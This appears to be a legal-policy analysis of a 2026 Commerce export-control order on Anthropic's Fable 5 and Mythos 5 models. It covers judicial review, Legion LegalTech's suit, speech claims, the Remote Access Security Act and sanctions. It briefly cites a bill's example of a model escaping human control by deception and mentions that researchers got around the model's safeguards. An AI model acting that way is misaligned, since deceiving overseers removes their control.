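A judge could conclude that Commerce misread ECRA in June 2026 and still have to leave the order on Anthropic in place. People who challenge a federal agency usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court decide for itself what the statute means and check whether the agency had evidence and sensible reasons. Congress removed most of that protection for export controls when it exempted Commerce's functions under ECRA from the APA's rules on public comment and its provisions on judicial review, in section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. The two exceptions concern hearings over certain civil penalties, so they don't help a company challenging a license requirement.

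A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers. Courts heard ultra vires suits long before Congress passed the APA in 1946, but plaintiffs rarely win them.

### The Changji Esquel case

The leading decision on ECRA is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Changji runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the US government says China imprisons Uyghurs and forces them to work. In July 2020, Commerce accused Changji of using forced labor and put it on the Entity List, which cuts foreign companies off from most US exports. Changji denied the accusation and sued.

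Changji relied mainly on the text of ECRA. Congress told Commerce to list foreign persons who threaten national security and foreign policy "pursuant to the policy" in one particular paragraph, which mentions weapons, terrorism, threatening military programs and attacks on infrastructure. Human rights appear only in a later paragraph, so Changji argued that Commerce could not list a company for abusing workers.

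In an APA case, the judges would have had to decide whether that was the better reading. But this was an ultra vires case, so Changji had to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that was "clear and mandatory." The judges found no such prohibition. They noted that Congress also let Commerce "undertake any other action as is necessary to carry out" ECRA, unless some law forbids it, and had named human rights among ECRA's purposes. They added that courts owe the executive extra deference on foreign affairs and national security. They called the claim "a Hail Mary pass" and upheld the lower court's refusal to suspend the listing while the case continued.

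Eleven days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had ruled against FedEx in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). FedEx objected to Commerce holding it liable for unknowingly helping customers break export rules. It argued that the strict test should apply only when Congress has barred every kind of review, and that ECRA barred only review under the APA. The court disagreed, and said a challenger must show that the agency "plainly and openly crossed a congressionally drawn line in the sand."

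### Which objections to the June order would survive?

Several of the best objections to the June order would fail this test. Anthropic and its supporters questioned whether Commerce had good evidence of a military-intelligence risk, but the D.C. Circuit said that courts should not use ultra vires review to "flyspeck" an agency's factual findings. A Chinese model's ability to find the same software flaws would therefore matter little.

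Arguments based on BIS's own regulations would be hardly more likely to succeed. The court doubted that an agency acts ultra vires by breaking its own rules, because this kind of review exists to enforce limits set by Congress. This is a problem for challengers because the most precise limits come from BIS, which listed the countries in section 744.22 and wrote that potential access is not a release.

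Mayer Brown argues that a pending bill to give BIS power over remote access reflects a view in Congress that BIS lacks that power now. Changji based a similar argument on a bill that both houses had passed in different versions, and the court gave the argument no weight.

A challenger would have to rely mainly on the text of ECRA. Congress gave Commerce power over exports of items, and a model that stays in Virginia has not been exported. The dispute in Changji's case was over Commerce's reason for restricting what everyone agreed were exports. In June, it was unclear whether Commerce was regulating an export at all. Regulating something that is not an export would be closer to the kind of error the judges called "jurisdictional or nearly so."

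The government would reply that nothing in ECRA expressly forbids Commerce from restricting access. Congress wrote that "export" *includes* certain acts, so a deferential court might find a broader reading wrong but not patently wrong. The government would also cite the "any other action" clause, on which it won the Changji case. That clause helps it less here, because the action must be necessary to carry out ECRA, and ECRA covers items and a short list of activities by US persons. If the clause covered anything useful to national security, Congress would hardly have needed the list. But in 2022 the D.C. Circuit was not persuaded by a similar argument about redundant provisions.

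The argument about section 4817 may be stronger. Its requirement that several agencies first identify the technology looks more like a specific command than anything Changji could cite. But Lutnick also relied on section 744.22. If that section independently supports the letter, a flaw in the section 4817 ground doesn't matter, and a challenger would again have to argue about a BIS regulation.

A challenger would probably win an ordinary APA case, at least for customers who only exchange text with the model. The government would have a better chance under the ultra vires test, although a court could still find it extreme to treat a chat session as an export of the model.

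A company could avoid the strict test by disobeying the order and defending itself in a prosecution. The government would then have to prove that the company had exported something, and the judge would interpret "export" in the usual way. But few executives would risk prison to get a ruling on the definition, and the court might still refuse to review some questions. In *United States v. Mandel* (1990), under an earlier export statute, the Ninth Circuit refused to let defendants contest Commerce's decision to put an item on the control list.

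### Would Loper Bright change the standard?

In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must find the best reading of an ambiguous statute themselves. The ruling overturned *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading. This change would help Anthropic a great deal if it could sue under the APA, because BIS could no longer win by showing that "export" might reasonably include access.

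But the Court based *Loper Bright* on section 706 of the APA, one of the sections from which Congress exempted ECRA. The D.C. Circuit also said in 2022 that ultra vires review is *more* deferential than *Chevron* was, so the end of *Chevron* doesn't obviously affect it. In June 2025, a year after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court itself used the "Hail Mary" comparison in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* and confirmed that a plaintiff must identify a specific prohibition.

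A challenger could answer that *Loper Bright* also drew on the much older principle that interpreting the law is the judge's job. A judge who took this view might first decide what ECRA means, then ask how far Commerce had departed from that meaning. This would produce a ruling on what "export" means, though the government would still win unless its error was obvious.

*BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney 2025) makes a similar forecast for the Entity List. Moloney thinks the decision threatens BIS's broad use of the term "national security" but expects courts to uphold BIS's determinations. The forecast may be less reliable for the June order, because Congress defined "export", while "national security" is vague and leaves more room for officials' judgment. Moloney also advises BIS to give listed companies factual reasons and cite the part of ECRA it is relying on. In June, Lutnick cited his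 authority but left out most of the facts.

### The tariff case and major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political importance must point to clear authorization from Congress. Under the ultra vires test, the challenger must instead point to a clear prohibition. If ECRA is unclear about access, the government loses under the major questions doctrine but wins under the ultra vires test, so the result may depend on which one a court applies.

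The Supreme Court most recently considered the major questions doctrine in relation to trade powers in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs on imports from all trading partners under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president "regulate" importation in an emergency. The government collected more than $200 billion from these tariffs, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). On February 20, 2026, the Court held 6 to 3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

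The six justices agreed on a fairly ordinary reading of the text. IEEPA's list of presidential powers doesn't mention tariffs or duties, and the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought it unnecessary, and the three dissenters wanted an exception for foreign affairs. The Regulatory Review concludes that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous." That seems right for national security cases, because only three justices have clearly said they would apply the doctrine to them, and they were writing about tariffs.

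The decision still helps critics of the June order. Six justices refused to read a broad trade power as covering something different in kind from the acts Congress had listed, and answering questions from a server arguably differs in kind from shipping an item. No president had ever found a tariff power in IEEPA, and the justices treated that as strong evidence that it didn't exist. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the June order an unprecedented use of export control laws. The history here is even worse for the government than a lack of precedent, because BIS had written three letters that supported the opposite view.

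The government has good replies. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the three justices who applied the doctrine stressed this and left open how they would treat "other powers that implicate foreign affairs." Restricting exports for national security is the main purpose of ECRA, so the government need not infer that power from a vague verb. The Court also distinguished section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president take such action "as he deems necessary" to adjust imports. ECRA's clause on "any other action" resembles that language but is narrower, because it covers actions that are necessary rather than actions the president deems necessary.

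Whether the June order was major is also debatable. It covered two products for 18 days, while one of the earlier cases involved $430 billion in student debt. But courts consider the power an agency claims as well as how the agency has used that power. If giving foreigners access to hosted software counts as exporting it, Commerce could require licenses for much of the American cloud industry's foreign business.

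In the successful challenge to the tariffs, the Supreme Court asked only whether IEEPA authorized what the president had done, and did not apply the ultra vires test. That suit came through the Court of International Trade, to which Congress had given exclusive jurisdiction over such cases. A challenger to the June order would want the same review but would first have to overcome section 4821.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

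Anthropic did not sue over the June order, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, an American company in San Jose, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Its developers include Canadians who work from Canada, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*. On June 23, Legion asked the federal trial court in Washington to vacate, or cancel, the order.

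Legion said it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5 and alleged that the order exceeded ECRA, IEEPA and the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Legion also argued that cloud access is not a release and that the model is protected as informational material. The ECRA claim is the most important. Section 4821 is an obvious obstacle to the APA claim, and Lutnick had not cited IEEPA, although Legion may have wanted to stop the government from invoking IEEPA instead.

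Legion also sought a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the order during the case. To get one, it had to show harm that a later victory could not repair. Legion argued that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact," as quoted in Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. Thubron also wrote that Anthropic had already restored Fable 5 with nationality checks, but Anthropic says Fable 5 returned on July 1.

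To sue, a customer needs *standing*, meaning an injury that the order caused and that a court could cure. Legion was injured when it lost a product it relied on. The government could argue that Anthropic caused the injury by shutting out everyone, including Americans, but that argument is weak for the Canadian developers, whom the order covered directly. It isn't strong for the Americans either, because courts accept injuries that follow predictably from how another company responds to the government, and Anthropic had no quick way to separate its users by nationality. Anthropic also restored Fable 5 the day after Lutnick lifted the requirement, which suggests that a court order would have helped.

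Legion's larger problem is that the case is probably moot. Lutnick lifted the requirement a week after Legion sued, and courts generally don't rule on an order that no longer exists. Legion could invoke an exception for defendants who stop the conduct they were sued over but remain free to resume it. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and said it would not put him back on the basis of the information it then had. The Supreme Court let him continue his suit anyway. Commerce has promised less, because it kept the right to reimpose the requirement. Legion could also argue that an order lasting 18 days will almost always end before a court can review it.

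The government would answer that it lifted the requirement because Anthropic had dealt with the flaw, not to escape a lawsuit, and that any new letter would involve different facts. In Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*, Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, worried that the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI. His fear is reasonable, but Legion would have to show that it was itself likely to be harmed again.

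As of early December 2026, neither a government answer to the complaint nor a ruling appears to be public. Anthropic, which is not a defendant, said after the filing that it was "grateful to the administration."

### Is access to a model speech?

Constitutional claims don't depend on the ultra vires test. In FedEx's case, for example, the trial judge separately considered whether Commerce had violated the company's right to due process, though FedEx lost on that claim too.

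Programmers have used the First Amendment against export controls before. In the 1990s, the government required a license to post most encryption source code on the internet. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student at Berkeley, and Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post similar programs for a course. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2 to 1 that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another. It held that the license requirement was a *prior restraint*, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. The requirement was unlawful because it gave officials too much discretion and gave applicants no adequate way to go to court. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that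 how far the government may regulate it depends also on its ability to make a computer do things.

Neither court settled whether the export rules were constitutional. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000.

These cases would help someone who wants to publish a model's source code. They are less useful for a hosted model, because its customers never see the code. The weights are also hard to describe as expression, because they are billions of numbers that people don't read to learn what someone else thinks.

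A model's answers are a better basis for a speech claim, although it isn't obvious whose speech they are. A lawyer who drafts a motion with Fable 5 is plausibly the speaker, using the model as a tool. Anthropic could argue that it expresses its own views by training the model to answer in certain ways. The First Amendment also protects readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the chatbot company Character.AI assert its users' First Amendment rights in a lawsuit against it, but declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

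The government's best reply is that it was regulating a hacking tool, not ideas. A court that accepted this would apply intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule can survive if it serves an important interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than it needs to. In January 2025, the Supreme Court applied that standard and upheld the law forcing the sale of TikTok. It deferred heavily to the government on national security, even though 170 million Americans used the app. The Court has also held that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a Canadian developer in Toronto could not bring the claim. Legion could still assert its own rights.

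The TikTok law, however, came from Congress and addressed one company's ties to China. The June order's breadth would be a serious weakness under intermediate scrutiny, although it hardly matters in an ultra vires case. The order was meant to keep exploits away from Russian intelligence, but it also stopped a Canadian in Seattle from asking a model for a poem. The lack of APA review could also hurt the government here, because the Ninth Circuit panel objected to the lack of judicial review in Bernstein's case. The government could respond that the rules on prior restraints apply to licensing schemes aimed at expression, and that section 744.22 covers aircraft parts as well as text.

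Anthropic might also claim that officials were punishing it for its own public statements, which wouldn't require a court to decide whether a model's answers are speech. In August 2026, a California federal judge accepted that argument against the Pentagon, finding that it had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in retaliation for the company's public criticism and not in response to a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. But in September, a divided D.C. Circuit panel ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither case involved export controls. To challenge the June order on this ground, Anthropic would need evidence of a retaliatory motive, and the government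 could respond that it acted because Amazon had found a way around the safeguards.

### Fair notice and reliance on the cloud letters

The Constitution's guarantee of due process also prevents the government from punishing people under a rule they could not have known about. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against two broadcasters because the Federal Communications Commission had announced its stricter policy only after the broadcasts. The same principle should protect Anthropic from penalties for offering Fable 5 to foreigners between June 9 and June 12, because BIS had been telling cloud companies for 17 years that such access was not an export.

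A fair notice challenge to the order itself would be much harder. Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license from then on, and due process doesn't entitle a company to keep operating under an old rule. Anthropic's best argument would be that the letter was too vague for a company to know that keeping its chat page running broke the law. The clearer wording of the June 26 letter would have made that argument much weaker.

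Fair notice may be more useful to other AI companies, since they received no letter and can still find the cloud opinions on BIS's website. Relying on those opinions in good faith would make a criminal conviction difficult, because ECRA's criminal penalties require a willful violation. It might not prevent a civil penalty. In the FedEx case, the D.C. Circuit let Commerce hold a company liable for aiding a violation without proving that the company knew about it.

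Reliance on past guidance is ordinarily a strong argument under the APA. An agency that reverses itself must acknowledge the change and consider the people who relied on its old position. In 2020, the Supreme Court stopped the government from ending a program for immigrants brought to the country as children, partly because officials had not considered the people relying on it. Section 4821 makes that argument unavailable in export cases, and courts almost never hold the government to its earlier advice on grounds of fairness alone.

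The letters may be more useful as evidence of what Congress meant by "export." BIS issued all three before 2018, when Congress passed ECRA, which preserved BIS's "determinations" and "other forms of administrative action" as well as its regulations. A challenger could argue that Congress thereby accepted BIS's view of cloud services along with the regulations.

The government would answer that Congress also allowed Commerce to modify or revoke whatever Congress had preserved. *Learning Resources* also helps the government. The Supreme Court refused in that case to assume that Congress had adopted one appeals court's reading of an older trade statute, because a single decision had not given the words a settled meaning. Three advisory letters carry less legal weight than an appeals court decision, though BIS took the same position in all three.

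## What authority would the Remote Access Security Act add?

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) in January 2026, five months before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access without having to treat it as an export.

Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in April 2025, after an earlier version had passed the House and stalled in the Senate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, according to Latham & Watkins. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows that Lawler then moved to suspend the rules, a procedure that limits debate, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22.

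Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act talked mostly about chips. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips, as reports suggest China is doing, would increase China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60 percent. But the text the House passed doesn't mention chips or China.

### Remote access as a separate power

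ECRA now gives the President one power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, and another over certain activities of US persons. The House text of the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would add a third, over "the remote access of items" by a foreign person. Under its definition, remote access has five elements:

1. A foreign person gets access to an item that is subject to US jurisdiction.
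2. The access is through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service.
3. The person is somewhere other than where the item is.
4. The access is purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent.
5. The Commerce Secretary has determined that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

Nothing has to cross the border, and the foreign person doesn't have to learn any technology. Whether a model is software or technology also matters much less, because the definition covers every kind of item and has no exclusion for object code.

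The third element would cover many foreigners inside the United States. For example, a Canadian in Seattle who uses a model on servers in Virginia is in a different place from the model, as is a British engineer in San Francisco who works on those servers. But the bill would not cover an American tourist in Paris, who is not a foreign person, so even this bill would not support all of the June order, which covered exports "to any destination worldwide."

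The fourth element excludes hardly anyone, because it describes the user's state of mind and nearly everyone who logs in to a model does so on purpose. Congress may have meant to let BIS penalize providers who are careless about their customers. The House added that the definition does not lower the state of mind that prosecutors must prove for a crime, so criminal penalties under ECRA, which include up to 20 years in prison, would still require a willful violation. BIS could also bar a violator from using remote access or providing it to others. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that BIS could pursue foreign companies as well as American ones.

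The bill would not itself require anyone to get a license. Latham & Watkins explains that BIS would first have to issue rules on which items need a license for remote access and how it will review applications. Until then, a company could serve foreign users as before.

Those rules could include more is-informed letters. ECRA already directs Commerce to maintain a process for telling people individually that they need a license to export, and the House bill would extend that process to remote access. The bill would also require Commerce to keep two congressional committees informed about planned remote-access regulations, including the risk they address and their economic effects, but it would give the committees no veto. A letter to one company is arguably not a regulation, so Commerce could say it had no duty to tell the committees about another letter like the one Anthropic received.

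The House did not amend section 4817 of ECRA, so Commerce's power to place interim controls on emerging technologies would still cover only exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It also kept ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act. A company that challenged a remote-access restriction would therefore still face the strict ultra vires test, but it could no longer use its best argument, that access is not an export.

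### The Senate's narrower text

Senators Dave McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons introduced their own version, S. 3519, on December 17, 2025. It has the same name and amends most of the same sections, but its definition covers far less (U.S. Congress, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

| Clause | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to US jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
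| Users | Any foreign person | A "foreign person of concern," linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| User's location | Anywhere other than where the item is | The same, but only outside the United States |
| Service | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) only |
| Risk | Use of the item "could pose a serious risk" | Use of the item "has demonstrated a serious risk" through software |
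| State of mind | Purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent | Not mentioned |
| Duration | Permanent | Ten years |
| Oversight | Keep two committees informed of planned rules | Keep Congress informed, and publish a report within a year |

The Senate bill gives examples of serious risk. One is training a model that makes it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, automatically attacks a wide range of computers, or escapes human control by deception. Other examples are gaining access to tools designed mainly for offensive hacking and conducting surveillance designed mainly to undermine human rights. Defensive work, such as reporting vulnerabilities, does not count. The list is not exhaustive, but it would give a company a better idea of what BIS might restrict than the House bill's general reference to national security and foreign policy.

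The words "has demonstrated" in the Senate text could make it harder for the Secretary to act in an emergency. The Secretary would need evidence that use of the item had already shown a serious risk, whereas the House text would allow action based on a prediction. The evidence could come from a different customer, since harmful use of one cluster of chips might show the risk of another. But it would be hard to find for a product released three days earlier, as Fable 5 was when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

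The Senate text is broader in one respect. Under ECRA, a company incorporated in the United States is not a foreign person, even if a Chinese company owns it. The House definition would not cover a Delaware subsidiary of a Beijing firm, although it could still cover the subsidiary's foreign employees. The Senate definition includes any entity whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so it would cover the Delaware subsidiary when the subsidiary rents chips from an office in Singapore.

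It also includes anyone "subject to the jurisdiction of" one of the four governments. This plainly covers someone living in Shanghai, even an American. It may also cover a Chinese citizen living in Toronto, because China can still apply some of its laws to its citizens abroad.

### Who would each version cover?

The House text appears to cover cases such as an engineer in Shenzhen sending prompts through an API to a model in Virginia. Baker McKenzie reads it as covering software as a service (SaaS) as well as IaaS, and IAPS thinks it could give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models.

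The provider might object that the engineer has access to the model's answers, not to the model. The House bill does not separately define "access." The 2024 version referred to access "to use the functions of the item," which describes an API quite well, but the House later dropped those words. The objection would probably fail anyway, because the current text still requires a finding about "the use of the item" and expressly mentions cloud services.

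The model must also be an item that BIS can control. According to Latham & Watkins, BIS generally understands "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" to mean subject to the EAR. Items subject to the EAR include unlisted EAR99 items, so the House text could cover a closed model even though BIS removed the only control list entry for model weights in November 2026. But BIS would first have to impose a license requirement by creating a new entry, writing an end-use rule or naming the model in a letter.

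The Senate text would not cover the engineer because no model weights are on the control list and an ordinary API is not IaaS. BIS could add an entry for weights, but only Congress could extend the text to ordinary APIs. The chips that run the model are on the list, but the engineer has not rented them as infrastructure.

The House text would apply in the same way to a user in Canada who sends the same prompts, because it does not distinguish between friendly and hostile countries. BIS could limit its rules to China, but the bill would not require it to. Under the Senate text, the user in Canada would be outside BIS's authority even if an API counted as IaaS.

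Both bills were written to cover chip rentals. If a company in Shenzhen rents 2,000 advanced chips in Virginia, either version would let BIS require a license once the Secretary had made the necessary finding. Senator McCormick's office (2025) used a Chinese firm renting a cluster as its example. This would add to BIS's power, because the November 2026 rule on remote access works through exports of chips and cannot restrict chips that stay in an American data center. However, the Senate text would no longer apply if the company sent its engineers to Seattle to use the chips from there. If a Canadian company rented the chips, only the House text could cover it.

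The published weights of an open-weight model are generally not subject to the EAR, so even under the House text BIS could not require a license for access to the model as an item. But if an American company hosts the model on advanced chips, BIS might argue that foreign users have remote access to the chips. That argument would have the strange result that BIS could stop a person in Toronto from using a hosted copy of a model they may lawfully download.

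IAPS thinks the Senate text is too narrow and recommends adding platform as a service, in which customers build on tools and machines that the provider manages. Without this addition, a laboratory that BIS had barred from renting chips directly could train its model on a managed service. The addition is sensible, but IAPS's proposed wording includes services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" a model, and a customer who sends prompts to a model arguably operates it. If Congress wants to exempt ordinary API users, it should define "operate" or omit the word.

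### Does the bill show that BIS lacks the power now?

Critics of the June order argue that Congress would not be writing a law on remote access if BIS already had the power to restrict it. Statements by the bill's sponsors support this argument. Latham & Watkins quotes one of them, McCormick, as saying that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors remotely train models on American chips. ARI's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (February 2026), a letter from supporters of the bill, also describes a "loophole" in export control law.

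The argument is somewhat persuasive as a description of what people believed. BIS had told cloud companies that they were not exporting anything, and legislators from both parties treated this as a gap that only a new law could close. It would be surprising if they had all overlooked a power that BIS already had.

The bill is weak evidence of what ECRA means, though. Congress passed ECRA in 2018, seven years before McCormick joined the Senate. The Supreme Court has warned against this kind of reasoning for decades, and in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990) it called a later proposal that does not become law "a particularly dangerous ground" for interpreting an earlier statute. A legislator may vote for a bill because the old law lacks a power, because the old law is unclear, or because a clear statement might prevent a lawsuit. Moolenaar, for instance, said the bill "makes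 it clear" that cloud computing is subject to export control law, which could equally describe a clarification or a change.

The government can also point out that McCormick was talking about chips. BIS could have some power over access to a model whose answers contain controlled technology, even if it has none over access to rented chips. When the House voted in January, Commerce had not yet claimed any power over access to a model.

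Courts can consider unenacted bills when they apply the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court thought it relevant that Congress had repeatedly considered and rejected programs like the one the agency had adopted. One chamber has passed the Remote Access Security Act by a huge margin, however, and the other has not voted, so Congress has not rejected it.

The inference would be much stronger if Congress enacted the Senate text. Courts usually presume that an amendment changes the law, and this one would set careful limits on the item, the user, the service and the duration. Those limits would achieve very little if BIS could already restrict any foreigner's access to any hosted model. Neither version includes a clause preserving whatever power over access BIS may already have, though such a clause would help the government defend the June order.

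### Objections and prospects

Cloud companies' immediate objection is the compliance burden. Wise, a trade lawyer at Crowell & Moring, warns that the bill "could significantly disrupt" compliance systems built over nearly 20 years on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export. Latham & Watkins advises companies to plan for losing access to cloud services while a license application is pending, and to consider screening customers by location and keeping records of who uses their systems.

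Those measures might be enough for a rule about Chinese companies renting thousands of chips, but they would not be enough for one about every foreign user of a popular model, because an internet address does not reveal citizenship, as Anthropic found in June. The House bill would permit BIS to write a rule that broad but would not require it, and Commerce has already shown that it is willing to restrict every foreign user at once.

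IAPS raises the related objection that too broad a bill could give the executive branch "sweeping authority over ordinary software services." The House definition covers any item subject to US jurisdiction, so BIS could restrict foreign access to design software or an online accounting program if the Secretary found a serious risk. The Secretary would struggle to make that finding honestly about an accounting program, but without ordinary judicial review, a court could do little about a weak finding. IAPS suggests that Congress could still include SaaS but specify what BIS may and may not control, so that officials have less reason to use provisions that do not fit AI models.

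The Senate sponsors seem to have had similar worries. Their bill would require Commerce to tell Congress how planned rules might affect the competitiveness of American cloud companies. Commerce's public report would have to cover users' privacy, compliance costs and faster licensing. BIS could still write a burdensome rule, though the ten-year limit would force Congress to look at the results.

In a June letter published by FDD Action (2026), a coalition urged Congress to pass the bill along with several measures on chips. The coalition described the bill as restricting companies affiliated with China and requiring providers to know their customers. But the House version is not limited to China, and neither version requires providers to identify their customers, although BIS could add that requirement in its rules.

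The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee after the House vote, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview* lists no later step. The Senate does not appear to have voted on either version by early December 2026. On June 26, Moolenaar and Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced a much milder proposal, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce and would not create a license requirement, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

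Congress often attaches export control measures to its annual defense bill, which it almost always passes. According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, three other bills had the best prospects in July of getting into the Senate's version. They were the AI OVERWATCH Act on chip exports, the Chip Security Act on chip tracking and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a December 8 Bloomberg report that the House's defense bill included the same three and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. Neither the Banks report nor the AIAIAI.FYI report names the Remote Access Security Act among the additions.

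One of the three, the AI OVERWATCH Act, mentions remote access. Before approving licenses for less advanced AI chips, Commerce would have to certify that the exports will not "facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties," according to a summary from Senator Banks's office (2026). Like BIS's November rule, this would be a condition on exporting chips. It would give BIS no power over a model hosted in Virginia.

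If the Senate does not pass the Remote Access Security Act before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will expire and its sponsors will have to start again, as they did after 2024. The November rule may have made the bill less urgent, because BIS has dealt with many of the foreign data centers that Moolenaar complained about. The clearest practical reason to pass it is still that Chinese companies rent chips inside the United States.

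### Blocking a model directly

Even the House bill would treat a dangerous model as a problem of foreign access, while other proposals would let the government block the model itself. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

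Under the draft, the government would have to persuade a judge before it could block the model. Export licensing works in nearly the opposite way. In June, Commerce imposed the restriction first, and Anthropic then had to apply for permission or persuade officials to change their minds. The draft's standard is also much higher than the "serious risk" standard in the House bill, because the danger would have to be both catastrophic and imminent.

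The difference would probably have decided the Fable 5 dispute. A judge applying the draft's standard would have asked what Amazon's researchers had found and what harm would follow if the model stayed online. The minor vulnerabilities that Anthropic described fall far short of an imminent catastrophe. The government might have had a better case against Mythos 5, given its offensive abilities, but it would have had to explain why a small group of vetted partners posed such a danger.

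The draft fits Anthropic's call in June for a statutory process. It also suits the company's interests, since it would rarely have to fear losing a product. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. They had reason to worry about the word "imminent," because a model can be dangerous long before anyone can show when it will cause harm, and it may have been in use for months by the time the government has proof. The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws. After the criticism, Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

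The usual argument for leaving the decision to an agency is that it can act quickly. Commerce stopped access to Fable 5 within hours, while a lawsuit can take years. But federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day when the danger is urgent, and they can hear secret evidence in private. A court order against the model could also protect people from American users, who can still use it under an export license requirement.

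## Could sanctions or other laws block access instead?

Since September 2024, the Treasury Department has prohibited American companies from selling some kinds of cloud software to anyone in Russia. It didn't have to show that any software left the United States, because sanctions law lets it restrict the service itself.

### What the President must declare

Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most US sanctions programs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute in the tariff case. The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* allows the President to use IEEPA only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The President must first declare a national emergency over that threat, and must make another declaration for any new threat. The President must also immediately send Congress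 a report that names any countries affected and explains why.

The flaw in Fable 5 was in an American product, but the government could argue that the threat came from foreign spies and criminals who might exploit it. It might not need to declare a new emergency, because the United States declared one over malicious cyber activity in 2015 and renewed it in March 2024, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). Anthropic could object that a powerful American model is a new threat, but courts have rarely second-guessed a president on such questions.

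In an emergency, the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* lets the President prohibit dealings in property if a foreign government or foreign national has "any interest" in it. OFAC generally defines property to include contracts and services. A developer in Toronto who buys API access has an interest in that contract, so the President could forbid the sale even if the weights stay in Virginia. Nobody would have to decide whether the model is an item or whether the customer has received a release.

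The power also extends to foreigners in the United States. A Canadian in Seattle is still a Canadian national, even with a green card, though the June order left out green card holders. The tariff ruling does little to weaken this use of IEEPA, because Congress expressly granted the power to "prohibit" transactions.

### The Russia measures

In April 2022, President Biden issued an executive order that let Treasury choose categories of services that Americans may not supply to Russia. OFAC's *Prohibition on Certain Information Technology and Software Services*, dated June 12, 2024, added cloud-based services for enterprise management software, which companies use to run their accounts, stock and staff, and for design and manufacturing software. The ban covers supply from the United States, or by a US person anywhere, to "any person located in the Russian Federation."

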